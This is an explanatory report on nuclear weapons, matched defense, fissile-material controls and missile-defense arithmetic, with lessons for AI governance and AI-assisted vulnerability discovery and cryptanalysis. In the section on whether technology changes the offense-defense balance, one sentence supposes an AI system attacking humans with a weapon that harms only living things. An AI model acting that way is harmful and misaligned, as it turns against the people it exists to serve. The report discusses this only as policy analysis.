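# Nuclear weapons, matched defense and the control of fissile material, with lessons for AI and other dual-use technologies

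## The two claims and the background they need

Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that get their explosive energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms (most modern ones add a second stage that fuses light atoms). The United States built the first ones in 1945 and used two against Japan that August. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. One warhead can destroy the center of a city, and no country has a defense that can reliably stop a large attack. Each weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments have tried for about eighty years to limit who can make or obtain either.

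People who draw lessons from this history usually make two claims, often without separating them. The first is that a defender who puts in as much money, skill and technology as the attacker stays reasonably safe against many dangerous technologies, which this report calls matched defense. Nuclear weapons are the standard exception, because a country could match its enemy's spending and still lose its cities. The second claim is that every bomb needs uranium or plutonium of a kind that few can produce, so restricting those materials has kept the number of nuclear-armed states low and partly made up for the missing defense.

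The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a version of both claims in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, though more cautiously than people who repeat them tend to. On defense, he writes only that a protective technology against nuclear weapons may not be possible. If it is not, the world will stay vulnerable permanently. On materials, he says that treaties and efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons are part of the reason only nine states have them, but he does not say how large a part.

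Either claim could be true without the other. In Bostrom's thought experiment of "easy nukes", Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass sets off a nuclear explosion. Defense in that world is no better than in ours, but a bomb needs no scarce material that governments could restrict. They could ban physics research, but somebody would leak or rediscover the trick. They could confiscate glass and batteries, but that would take police raids and constant surveillance, and Bostrom expects that many cities would still be destroyed. Conversely, a cheap and reliable shield against nuclear attack would refute the claim about defense, but the controls on material would work as well as before.

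"Made up for" also needs some care, because restricting fissile material reduces the number of actors who could launch a nuclear attack but doesn't protect against a missile from a state that already has nuclear weapons.

### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are isotopes of uranium, so both have 92 protons. The number in each name is the total of protons and neutrons, so uranium-238 has three more neutrons than uranium-235.

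Fission is the splitting of a nucleus. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two smaller ones and releases energy. It also releases one or more fast neutrons, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains. These can split other nuclei in turn, and under the right conditions the process keeps itself going, which is called a chain reaction.

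The course of the reaction then depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If *k* equals 1, it runs at a steady rate, which is what reactor operators want. If *k* is above 1, it grows, and it can grow very fast. If every fission led to two more, ten rounds of doubling would give about a thousand fissions in the latest round, and eighty rounds would give about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. Reactors and bombs rely on the same process. According to *Fissile Material Basics*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), a reactor keeps fission under control and draws off the energy, while a weapon releases the energy all at once.

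Some neutrons always escape through the surface of the material or fail to split a nucleus, and in a small piece too many are lost for the chain reaction to continue. *Nuclear Weapons 101*, from Columbia University's K=1 Project, explains that this is why there is a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

Very few materials can do this. Being radioactive is not enough. Cobalt and cesium, which hospitals and industry have long used as radiation sources, cannot sustain a fission chain reaction at all, as NTI's *Nuclear 101* points out (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit). Someone could scatter them to contaminate a street, but no quantity of either would produce a nuclear explosion. Most uranium will not do either. Uranium-238 makes up more than 99% of the metal as it comes out of the ground, and it absorbs or slows too many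 neutrons for a chain reaction to keep going in it. That leaves uranium-235, which occurs in nature in small amounts, and plutonium-239, which for practical purposes does not occur in nature. (Uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium, would also work, but it has played almost no part in actual arsenals.)

"Fissile" means different things in physics and arms control. In physics, a fissile isotope is one that slow neutrons can split, and ordinary reactor fuel contains some. In arms control, fissile material is material that can sustain an *explosive* chain reaction, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute to count.

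### Enrichment, plutonium separation and reactor fuel

There are two routes from uranium ore to such material.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Enrichment is slow because uranium-235 and the more common isotope, uranium-238, behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Plants have to separate them using the difference in their weight, which is little more than 1%. Most plants now do this by spinning uranium in gas form through long series of centrifuges. The same basic process makes both reactor fuel and weapons material, which complicates policy.

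Nuclear reactors produce plutonium as they run. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns, after two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. The used fuel is typically around 1% plutonium, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so the two can be separated chemically. The industry calls this reprocessing, and the product is separated plutonium. Until then, radiation from the waste makes the fuel dangerous to approach and hard to steal.

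Plutonium has grades too, but they depend on how much of the isotope plutonium-240 it contains. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up in it, and weapon builders want little of that isotope. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) puts weapons-grade plutonium at less than 7% plutonium-240 and reactor-grade at 19% or more, with fuel-grade in between.

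| Material | What defines it | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 0.7% uranium-235 | Mines, and fuel for a few reactor types |
| Low-enriched uranium | Under 20% uranium-235, mostly 3–5% | Power reactors |
| Highly enriched uranium | 20% uranium-235 or more | Weapons, naval reactors, some research reactors |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 19% plutonium-240 or more | Used fuel from power reactors |
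| Weapons-grade plutonium | Less than 7% plutonium-240 | Weapons |

The plutonium rows do not separate safe material from dangerous material. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group with an interest in the answer, objects to the inference that plutonium isotopes labeled "non-fissile" cannot serve as nuclear explosives. Official practice supports the objection, since the International Atomic Energy Agency applies one threshold quantity to nearly all plutonium, whatever its grade. Uranium fuel enriched to 4%, by contrast, cannot explode like a bomb and would have to be enriched much further before it could be used in one.

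A great deal of weapons material already exists. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes, cites an estimate of 1,245 metric tons of weapon-ready HEU worldwide, of which 1,100 tons are in weapons or available to weapons programs.

### Who has the weapons

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or capability to new holders. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine nuclear-armed states: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, India, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its weapons. Bostrom reports that no terrorist or other non-state group is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon.

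SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, meaning that armed forces could use them, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States had almost 86% of the total, and the other seven had about 1,700 warheads.

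The total is far below the Cold War peak of about 70,000, and it is still falling. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), the Yearbook chapter behind these figures, attributes the fall entirely to Russia and the United States taking apart old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, and China's arsenal grew from around 600 to about 620. Specialists call this growth of existing arsenals "vertical" proliferation, and it can happen while the number of owners stays the same. The claim about materials concerns the number of owners, which was nine when Bostrom wrote in 2019 and is nine now.

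All these counts are estimates, because governments publish little, and less than they used to. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, ending the release of official data under it. Kristensen and Korda therefore work from what they can learn about each country's forces and from how much plutonium and HEU it has probably produced. For North Korea, SIPRI estimates around 60 assembled warheads plus enough fissile material for at least 30 more. Outsiders can make such an estimate for a secretive state because bombs need material that is produced in limited amounts at large facilities.

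### Dual use, the treaty and the agency

A dual-use technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. Enrichment and reprocessing are both dual-use, and India is the usual example of civilian nuclear technology being used for weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, India used a civilian program for breeder reactors (reactors that make more fissile material than they consume) as cover and obtained a reprocessing facility that it then used for its weapons program. Banning the technology would also stop peaceful uses, such as making fuel for power stations, so governments have mostly tried to permit those uses and monitor them.

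The main legal instrument for this is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and binds every other member not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to work toward disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is under strain, and in May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

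The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, does the checking. It works with more than 170 member countries, according to a Quartz piece on whether it could serve as a model for AI. Its two jobs conflict somewhat. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and it applies safeguards, the measurements, seals, cameras and inspections it uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It has no troops and cannot punish anyone. If inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, the agency's board can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, and governments then decide how to respond.

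### Why AI policy takes up the comparison

When people in AI cite the nuclear precedent, they tend to have this agency in mind more than the bomb. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for projects that aim at superintelligence, their term for AI systems dramatically more capable than even human-level general AI. An international authority could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment for any project above a set threshold of capability or computing resources. Projects well below the threshold would be exempt. The Independent's *Sam Altman warns open-source AI could enable pathogens* quotes Altman saying at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI, shortly after he had warned that freely available biological models could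 help people create new pathogens. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also held up the agency as an example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary that rejects the comparison.

The nuclear case is attractive as a model for AI because nuclear weapons need a scarce input. Part of the appeal is also that AI is dual-use and that the people building it describe the worst outcomes as catastrophic, but plenty of other technologies are dual-use, and some are very dangerous. Despite its objections, AI Frontiers gives the same account of why nuclear control is possible: plutonium and enriched uranium are not widely available, so access to them can be controlled. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" hope that compute, the processing power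 used to train and run AI systems, could be controlled in a similar way, since it comes from specialized chips that very few companies can make. Altman and his co-authors relied on this idea in 2023, when they wrote that tracking compute and energy use might make their proposal workable.

By 2026 the companies were asking for several forms of oversight, of which the nuclear model was only one. In July, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) described plans from Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that all called for independent testing of the most capable models and a single standards body under US leadership. Amodei based his plan on the American aviation regulator, which can ground aircraft. In September Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for global cooperation on safety standards, one day after President Trump told the General Assembly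 that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

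## When equal effort by defenders is enough

Whether matched defense works depends on what political scientists call the offense-defense balance. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival adds to forces that could attack it. If less than a dollar is enough, two rivals with similar budgets can both be fairly safe, and arms races tend to die down because each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it. If it takes more, equal budgets leave both sides exposed, and attacking first starts to look sensible.

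In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance more strictly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This inverts Jervis's fraction, so a balance of 3 to 1 favors the defender, who needs only about 33 cents to offset each dollar the attacker spends. Jervis had counted the advantage of moving first as part of the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann treated it as a separate subject, though it is hard to separate from the balance in computer security.

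Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, define the offense-defense balance relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The English Channel made Britain easy to defend against an army but helped much less against bombers.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for an attack to succeed can change with the amount spent, though people often quote it as a constant. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defense, it doesn't follow that $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little because the attacker can go around it, so extending it along the whole border makes it far more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost,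 and Germany planned its 1940 attack to take advantage of the gap.

So they replace the constant with a function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One can then hold the ratio of A to D fixed and see how the attacker's expected success changes as both grow.

Their model of a ground invasion can be worked by hand. Suppose a border has ten points where an army could attack, and at most one unit of force can usefully fight at each. An attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and loses two soldiers for each defender it meets. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. Even when the two armies are equal, the result depends on their size. With one unit each, the attacker sends everything to one point, meets a tenth of a unit there,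 and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. They show that it appears whenever four things are true:

- a fully defended point holds;
- at some budget the defender can fully defend every point;
- at lower budgets there are gaps worth attacking;
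- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and succeeds to some degree if it gets through anywhere.

The second is the demanding one, and they doubt that missile defense can meet it.

### A program with a hundred flaws

The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *f*. Defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders have not (a "zero-day"), so the expected number of usable flaws is 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*).

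That gives 9 at *f* = 0.1, 25 at 0.5 (the worst case), 9 again at 0.9, and about 1 at 0.99. The security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding and fixing flaws does little good, since attackers seldom come across the same ones. In this example he is right at *f* = 0.1, where attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have fixed only one of them, but at *f* = 0.9 attackers find 90 and defenders have already fixed 81 of those.

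Even nine open flaws may be too many if an attacker needs only one. Suppose the defenders have found and fixed 50 of the 100. The attacker needs to find only two, because on average one of them will still be open, so the defenders have done 25 times as much work. If the defenders have fixed 90, the attacker has to find ten. The two sides' efforts become about equal only when the defenders have fixed 99, because the attacker then has to find all 100. Equal effort therefore keeps the number of open flaws low well before it keeps out an attacker who needs only one.

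The arithmetic also depends on three assumptions. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, effort turns up flaws at a steady rate until none are left. If searchers keep finding flaws they have already found, which seems more realistic, then getting from 90% to 99% takes as much effort as getting from zero to 90%. No new flaws are added in the model, but real programmers add them every week. Finally, the two sides search independently in the model, but in practice they may use similar AI tools and find similar flaws, which helps the defender. If they found exactly the same flaws, and the defenders fixed them all immediately, attackers would have none left to exploit.

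The example's most generous assumption is that defenders fix flaws "at once". Suppose they fix only a share *p* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The number of useful flaws is then 100 × *f* × (1 − *pf*), which gives the following values, rounded to whole numbers.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All found flaws fixed in time | 90% fixed in time | Half fixed in time |
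|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 | 50 |

The improvement at high effort disappears in the last column. If half or fewer of the flaws defenders find are fixed in time, better searching by both sides never reduces the number of useful flaws.

### AI-assisted patching in 2026

This became a practical question in April 2026, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave companies that maintain important software early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more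 than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which publish their code and are often maintained by volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

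That is a patch rate of 14%. If defenders in the example patched only 14% of the flaws they found, with each side still finding 90%, about 79 of the 100 flaws would stay useful to attackers instead of 9. The comparison is harsh, since Anthropic had only just sent many of the reports and probably missed some of the patches. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. But Anthropic conceded that there was also a real problem, as some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, and customers using another Claude model patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

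By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The number fixed is in dispute. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none had been fixed, that Anthropic was withholding the details, and that Mythos was no better at finding flaws than other models. In November the security vendor VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 37,966 findings, 217 of them labeled "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

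*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) argues that part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. The ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches a vulnerability in its own product, the fix isn't counted. So 217 is a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities the whole project has fixed, and no outsider can make a good one. It is better evidence about volunteer-maintained software, where the gap between vulnerabilities found and fixed is so wide that *p* would be far below a half even after generous corrections.

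An open flaw does not always lead to an attack, though. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This may mean that most of the flaws are hard to use, or that attackers have been slow to get comparable tools.

### Cryptography before and after December 2026

Cryptography is the classic case of a field that favors defense. In Jervis's terms, the defender can offset a dollar spent on attack with a tiny fraction of a cent. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys a second, would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user.

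This all assumes that the attacker has no better method than guessing. The systems that let two strangers set up a secure connection rely on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many capable people have tried to find fast solutions and failed, so a sudden improvement in the ability to search for one could make those connections insecure.

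In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with the AI model Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a modestly faster attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, since anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. Even when a computer has checked the proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

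Green also thought the timing was good. Willison (2026) quotes Green as noting that the world is already replacing its older public-key systems with "post-quantum" ones based on newer problems, and that a new tool for breaking such systems is most useful before everyone has settled on the replacements. The timing would not help if AI undermined all the hard problems together.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Both have brought forward their own move to the new standards, which had been several years away,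 to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft had backed the government's call for everyone to move as soon as possible. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the announcement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

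That seems a fair reading, but the classic case for defense looks weaker. The enormous advantage of long keys lasts only until somebody finds a shortcut, and AI has now found shortcuts in systems that people use. Such a weakness affects every product that uses the same mathematics, so no single patch removes it and everybody has to switch. Defenders could start switching this month because NIST, worried about quantum computers rather than AI, had spent years preparing replacements. Ten years ago they would have had no finished standard to switch to.

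Switching to new standards also doesn't protect messages that have already been intercepted. Somebody who recorded encrypted traffic in 2020 still has the recording, and could read it if a weakness allows decryption. The public doesn't know whether the December findings would allow this. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms, so outsiders can't yet work out how much easier any attack has become.

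### When parity protects

These cases suggest four conditions. First, the weak points must be finite in number and fixable faster than new ones appear. Otherwise the defender never reaches the part of the curve that favors defense, as seems to be happening in volunteer-run software. Cryptography is an unusual case that meets this condition because it has very few weak points, even though each takes years to fix.

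Defenders must also be able to tolerate a single loss. At *f* = 0.99, about one useful flaw remains. A shop or a bank can usually tolerate that, because it can restore its files and refund its customers, but a hospital or a water company is less able to. If a defense stops 99 of 100 nuclear warheads, the remaining one still destroys a city center.

Defenders also need to be able to notice an attack. A bank that is a Glasswing partner used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. The bank could act because the attack left traces before the money was gone. Someone who breaks a cipher and reads intercepted traffic leaves no traces, so the victims may keep using the broken system for years.

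Finally, defenders need to be able to act first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model doesn't include head starts because both sides invest in a single round, but in practice the order matters a lot. A developer can let defenders use a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did, and the owner of a program can repair it before selling it. A head start is temporary, though. In May, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. By August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were warning in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put that window at months.

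These conditions matter less if technology rarely changes the balance, as Maxwell Tabarrok has argued. Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of population since 1400, which fluctuates from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons went from swords to nuclear bombs. Computing power has also become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the world. Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend too. An invader must hold what it takes and a hacker needs secure computers, so an invention that makes attack easier also exposes attackers to new threats. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* similarly compares fears of a badly upset balance to the peak-oil predictions of the early 2000s.

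Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths are a poor measure of the balance, because wars can last longer and kill more people when defense is strong, as the First World War did. Territory might be a better measure, and it shows a clear trend toward concentration, with Russia, Canada, China and the United States now holding about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe also argued that a brief offensive advantage can be enough for conquest, and that the conquered are not helped if their conqueror later has to worry about defense. An AI system attacking humans might not need to defend itself against its own weapon at all if that weapon harmed only living things.

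O'Keefe's last point was that the worst wars have become deadlier, with several since 1600 killing more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide. A commenter replied that wars have mostly spread over wider areas. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population where it was fought, yet it barely shows on a graph of worldwide deaths. The objection is good, but it also counts against Tabarrok, because a worldwide average can hide a complete collapse of defense in one country. The record on hacking is closer to the present question, but most of it comes from decades when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person a long time.

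### Speeding up defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people can deliberately shift the balance between attack and defense. His essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means prioritizing technologies that favor defense rather than slowing down or speeding up all technology. His examples include vaccines, clean indoor air and cryptography. Much of the appeal is political. Bostrom's remedy for a world of easily made weapons involves a great deal of surveillance, and someone must be trusted to run it, while a vaccine or a secure operating system protects people without requiring that kind of trust decision.

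Critics answer that the balance between offense and defense depends on the particular conflict, while the plan treats it as a property of inventions. A state has a reason not to use pathogens if it fears they will spread back across its border, and good vaccines weaken that reason. A shield can likewise make its owner more willing to attack, since retaliation would do less harm, and rivals who see it being built may arm in response. These critics think inventions do less for peace than alliances and working institutions do, and that spending on defensive technology can take attention away from those alliances and institutions.

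The objection is weaker for fixing software, because a patched browser threatens nobody. But attackers and defenders can use the same tool to find flaws. Mythos Preview helped defenders more than attackers in April because Anthropic chose who could use it, and developers have to keep making that choice as the tools spread. The Hacker News reported that in October Anthropic extended access with fewer safeguards to more security teams it had vetted.

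## Why equal defense fails against nuclear attack

On August 28, 1944, 101 German V-1 flying bombs approached England, and the defenders shot down 97 of them, their best result of the campaign. Four reached London. Two years later, the American strategist Bernard Brodie cited that day in *The Absolute Weapon*, one of the first books on nuclear strategy. He wrote that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors in London would not have considered the record good.

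Before 1945, an air defense could let most attackers through and still win. Bombers had to return many times to destroy a city, and a force that lost 10% of its aircraft on every raid would have about a third of them left after ten raids. Wearing the attacker down this way doesn't work against nuclear weapons, because a single bomb that gets through can destroy the city. Equal effort protects a defender only under certain conditions, one of which is that the defender can tolerate a single loss. Nuclear attack violates that condition, so equal defense fails even if the others are met.

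If each of *n* warheads independently gets through with probability *q*, then on average *nq* get through, and the chance that none does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of warheads stopped | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Average number getting through out of 100 | Chance of stopping all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 60% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

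Interception rates of 80% or 95% would be excellent in most wars. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a recent example. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israel, the United States and their partners shot down perhaps 60 to 80% of the rest. About ten warheads hit their targets, mainly air bases, and did little damage. Most people reasonably called that a success. If those ten had been nuclear warheads and had hit cities, they would have killed a large part of Israel's population.

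### What the American test record implies

Only one system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, defends the continental United States against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, meant to stop a limited attack, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that tries to collide with the warhead in space. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999, or 55%.

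To have a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, the defender must stop each one with a probability of about 99.9%, because 0.999¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.9. If a single shot misses 45% of the time, eight shots all miss with probability 0.0017, slightly above the 0.001 allowed, and nine all miss with probability 0.0008. The defender therefore needs nine interceptors per warhead, or 900 altogether, about twenty times the number in place. In 2021 the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, counted 12 hits in 19 attempts. At that rate, seven interceptors per warhead would be enough.

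The defender would use far fewer interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. If each shot had a 55% chance of success, the defender would need fewer than two interceptors per warhead on average, plus a reserve for warheads that took more. But the system has never been tested this way, and the Society's study group doubts that its sensors could reliably confirm that a warhead had been destroyed. The plan is instead to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, which would use up the whole stock on about ten objects.

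The shots probably aren't independent, although all of this assumes they are. Interceptors in one system share radars, software and often a design, so whatever makes the first one miss may make the other eight miss too. If there is a one-in-five chance that a shared failure makes them all miss, the chance of stopping the attack can't exceed 80%, however many interceptors the defender buys.

Decoys are the most likely cause of a shared failure. There is no air in space to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the sensors can't tell them apart, all nine interceptors may chase the balloon. The defender could shoot at everything, but nine convincing decoys beside each warhead would raise the number of targets from 100 to 1,000 and the number of interceptors needed from 900 to 9,000. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only in about the last ten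 seconds of flight. By then only interceptors close to the place under attack can help, and each interceptor site protects a small area.

The 55% comes from tests under easy conditions. Only two of the tests used targets that simulated warheads from missiles of intercontinental range. In every successful test, the testers chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor with the difference in advance. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once. However, the record combines results from early prototypes and later designs, and a new interceptor could well do better. CSIS reports that its first flight demonstration has slipped to 2029.

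### The cost of stopping one more missile

Even if engineers solved all of this, the attacker could still build more missiles. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, proposed a test for new defenses in 1985, when Reagan wanted a missile shield in space. A defense had to survive an attack, and adding to it had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome it. Otherwise the other side would build more missiles, and both sides would have spent a great deal to be no safer than before, or less safe.

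Specialists express the second part of Nitze's test as the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping one more weapon divided by the cost of adding it. A defense passes if the ratio is below 1. The American Physical Society estimates that adding an ICBM costs about $20 million, based on the cost of the American Minuteman III, and that a current ground-based interceptor costs about $70 million.

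| Defense against one more missile | Cost to the defender | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four ground-based interceptors | $280 million | 14 |
| Nine ground-based interceptors | $630 million | About 30 |
| 780 interceptor satellites at $22 million each | $17 billion | About 860 |

These figures are rough because they mix 2021 and 2026 dollars and leave out the cost of the attacker's warheads and silos and the defender's radars. But the gap is so wide that better accounting would hardly close it. If each side spent $20 billion, the attacker could buy 1,000 missiles and the defender 285 interceptors. At four interceptors per missile, the defender could shoot at 71 missiles and would have nothing left for the other 929.

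The satellites in the last row of the table are meant to avoid the decoy problem by intercepting a missile while its engines are still burning. The engines burn for three to five minutes after launch, and during that time the missile usually hasn't released any warheads or balloons. An interceptor has to be nearby to reach it so quickly. If the missile is launched from a large country, or from a small one with unfriendly neighbors, that often means putting the interceptor in orbit. But satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any given moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile in time.

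The Society's study group estimated that a defender would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to have one in range of a single liquid-fueled North Korean ICBM, and 1,600 for the newer solid-fueled type, which burns out in under three minutes. Ten solid-fueled missiles fired together would require 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 if commanders wanted 30 seconds to decide whether to shoot. The number of interceptors needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles because the missiles are launched almost simultaneously. If the launches were more than about 200 seconds apart, other interceptors would have time to move into range, but an attacker has no reason to space them out.

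The group concluded that one extra $20 million missile would force the defender to spend about 1,000 times as much. That estimate relied partly on satellite launch prices that have since dropped sharply. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a national missile defense based on President Trump's order for what is now called Golden Dome would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with 60% of that going to interceptors in space. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the CBO assumed a very low launch price of $500 per kilogram, and launches made up less than 5% of the space layer's cost. The space layer would still need 7,800 satellites to engage ten missiles at a time.

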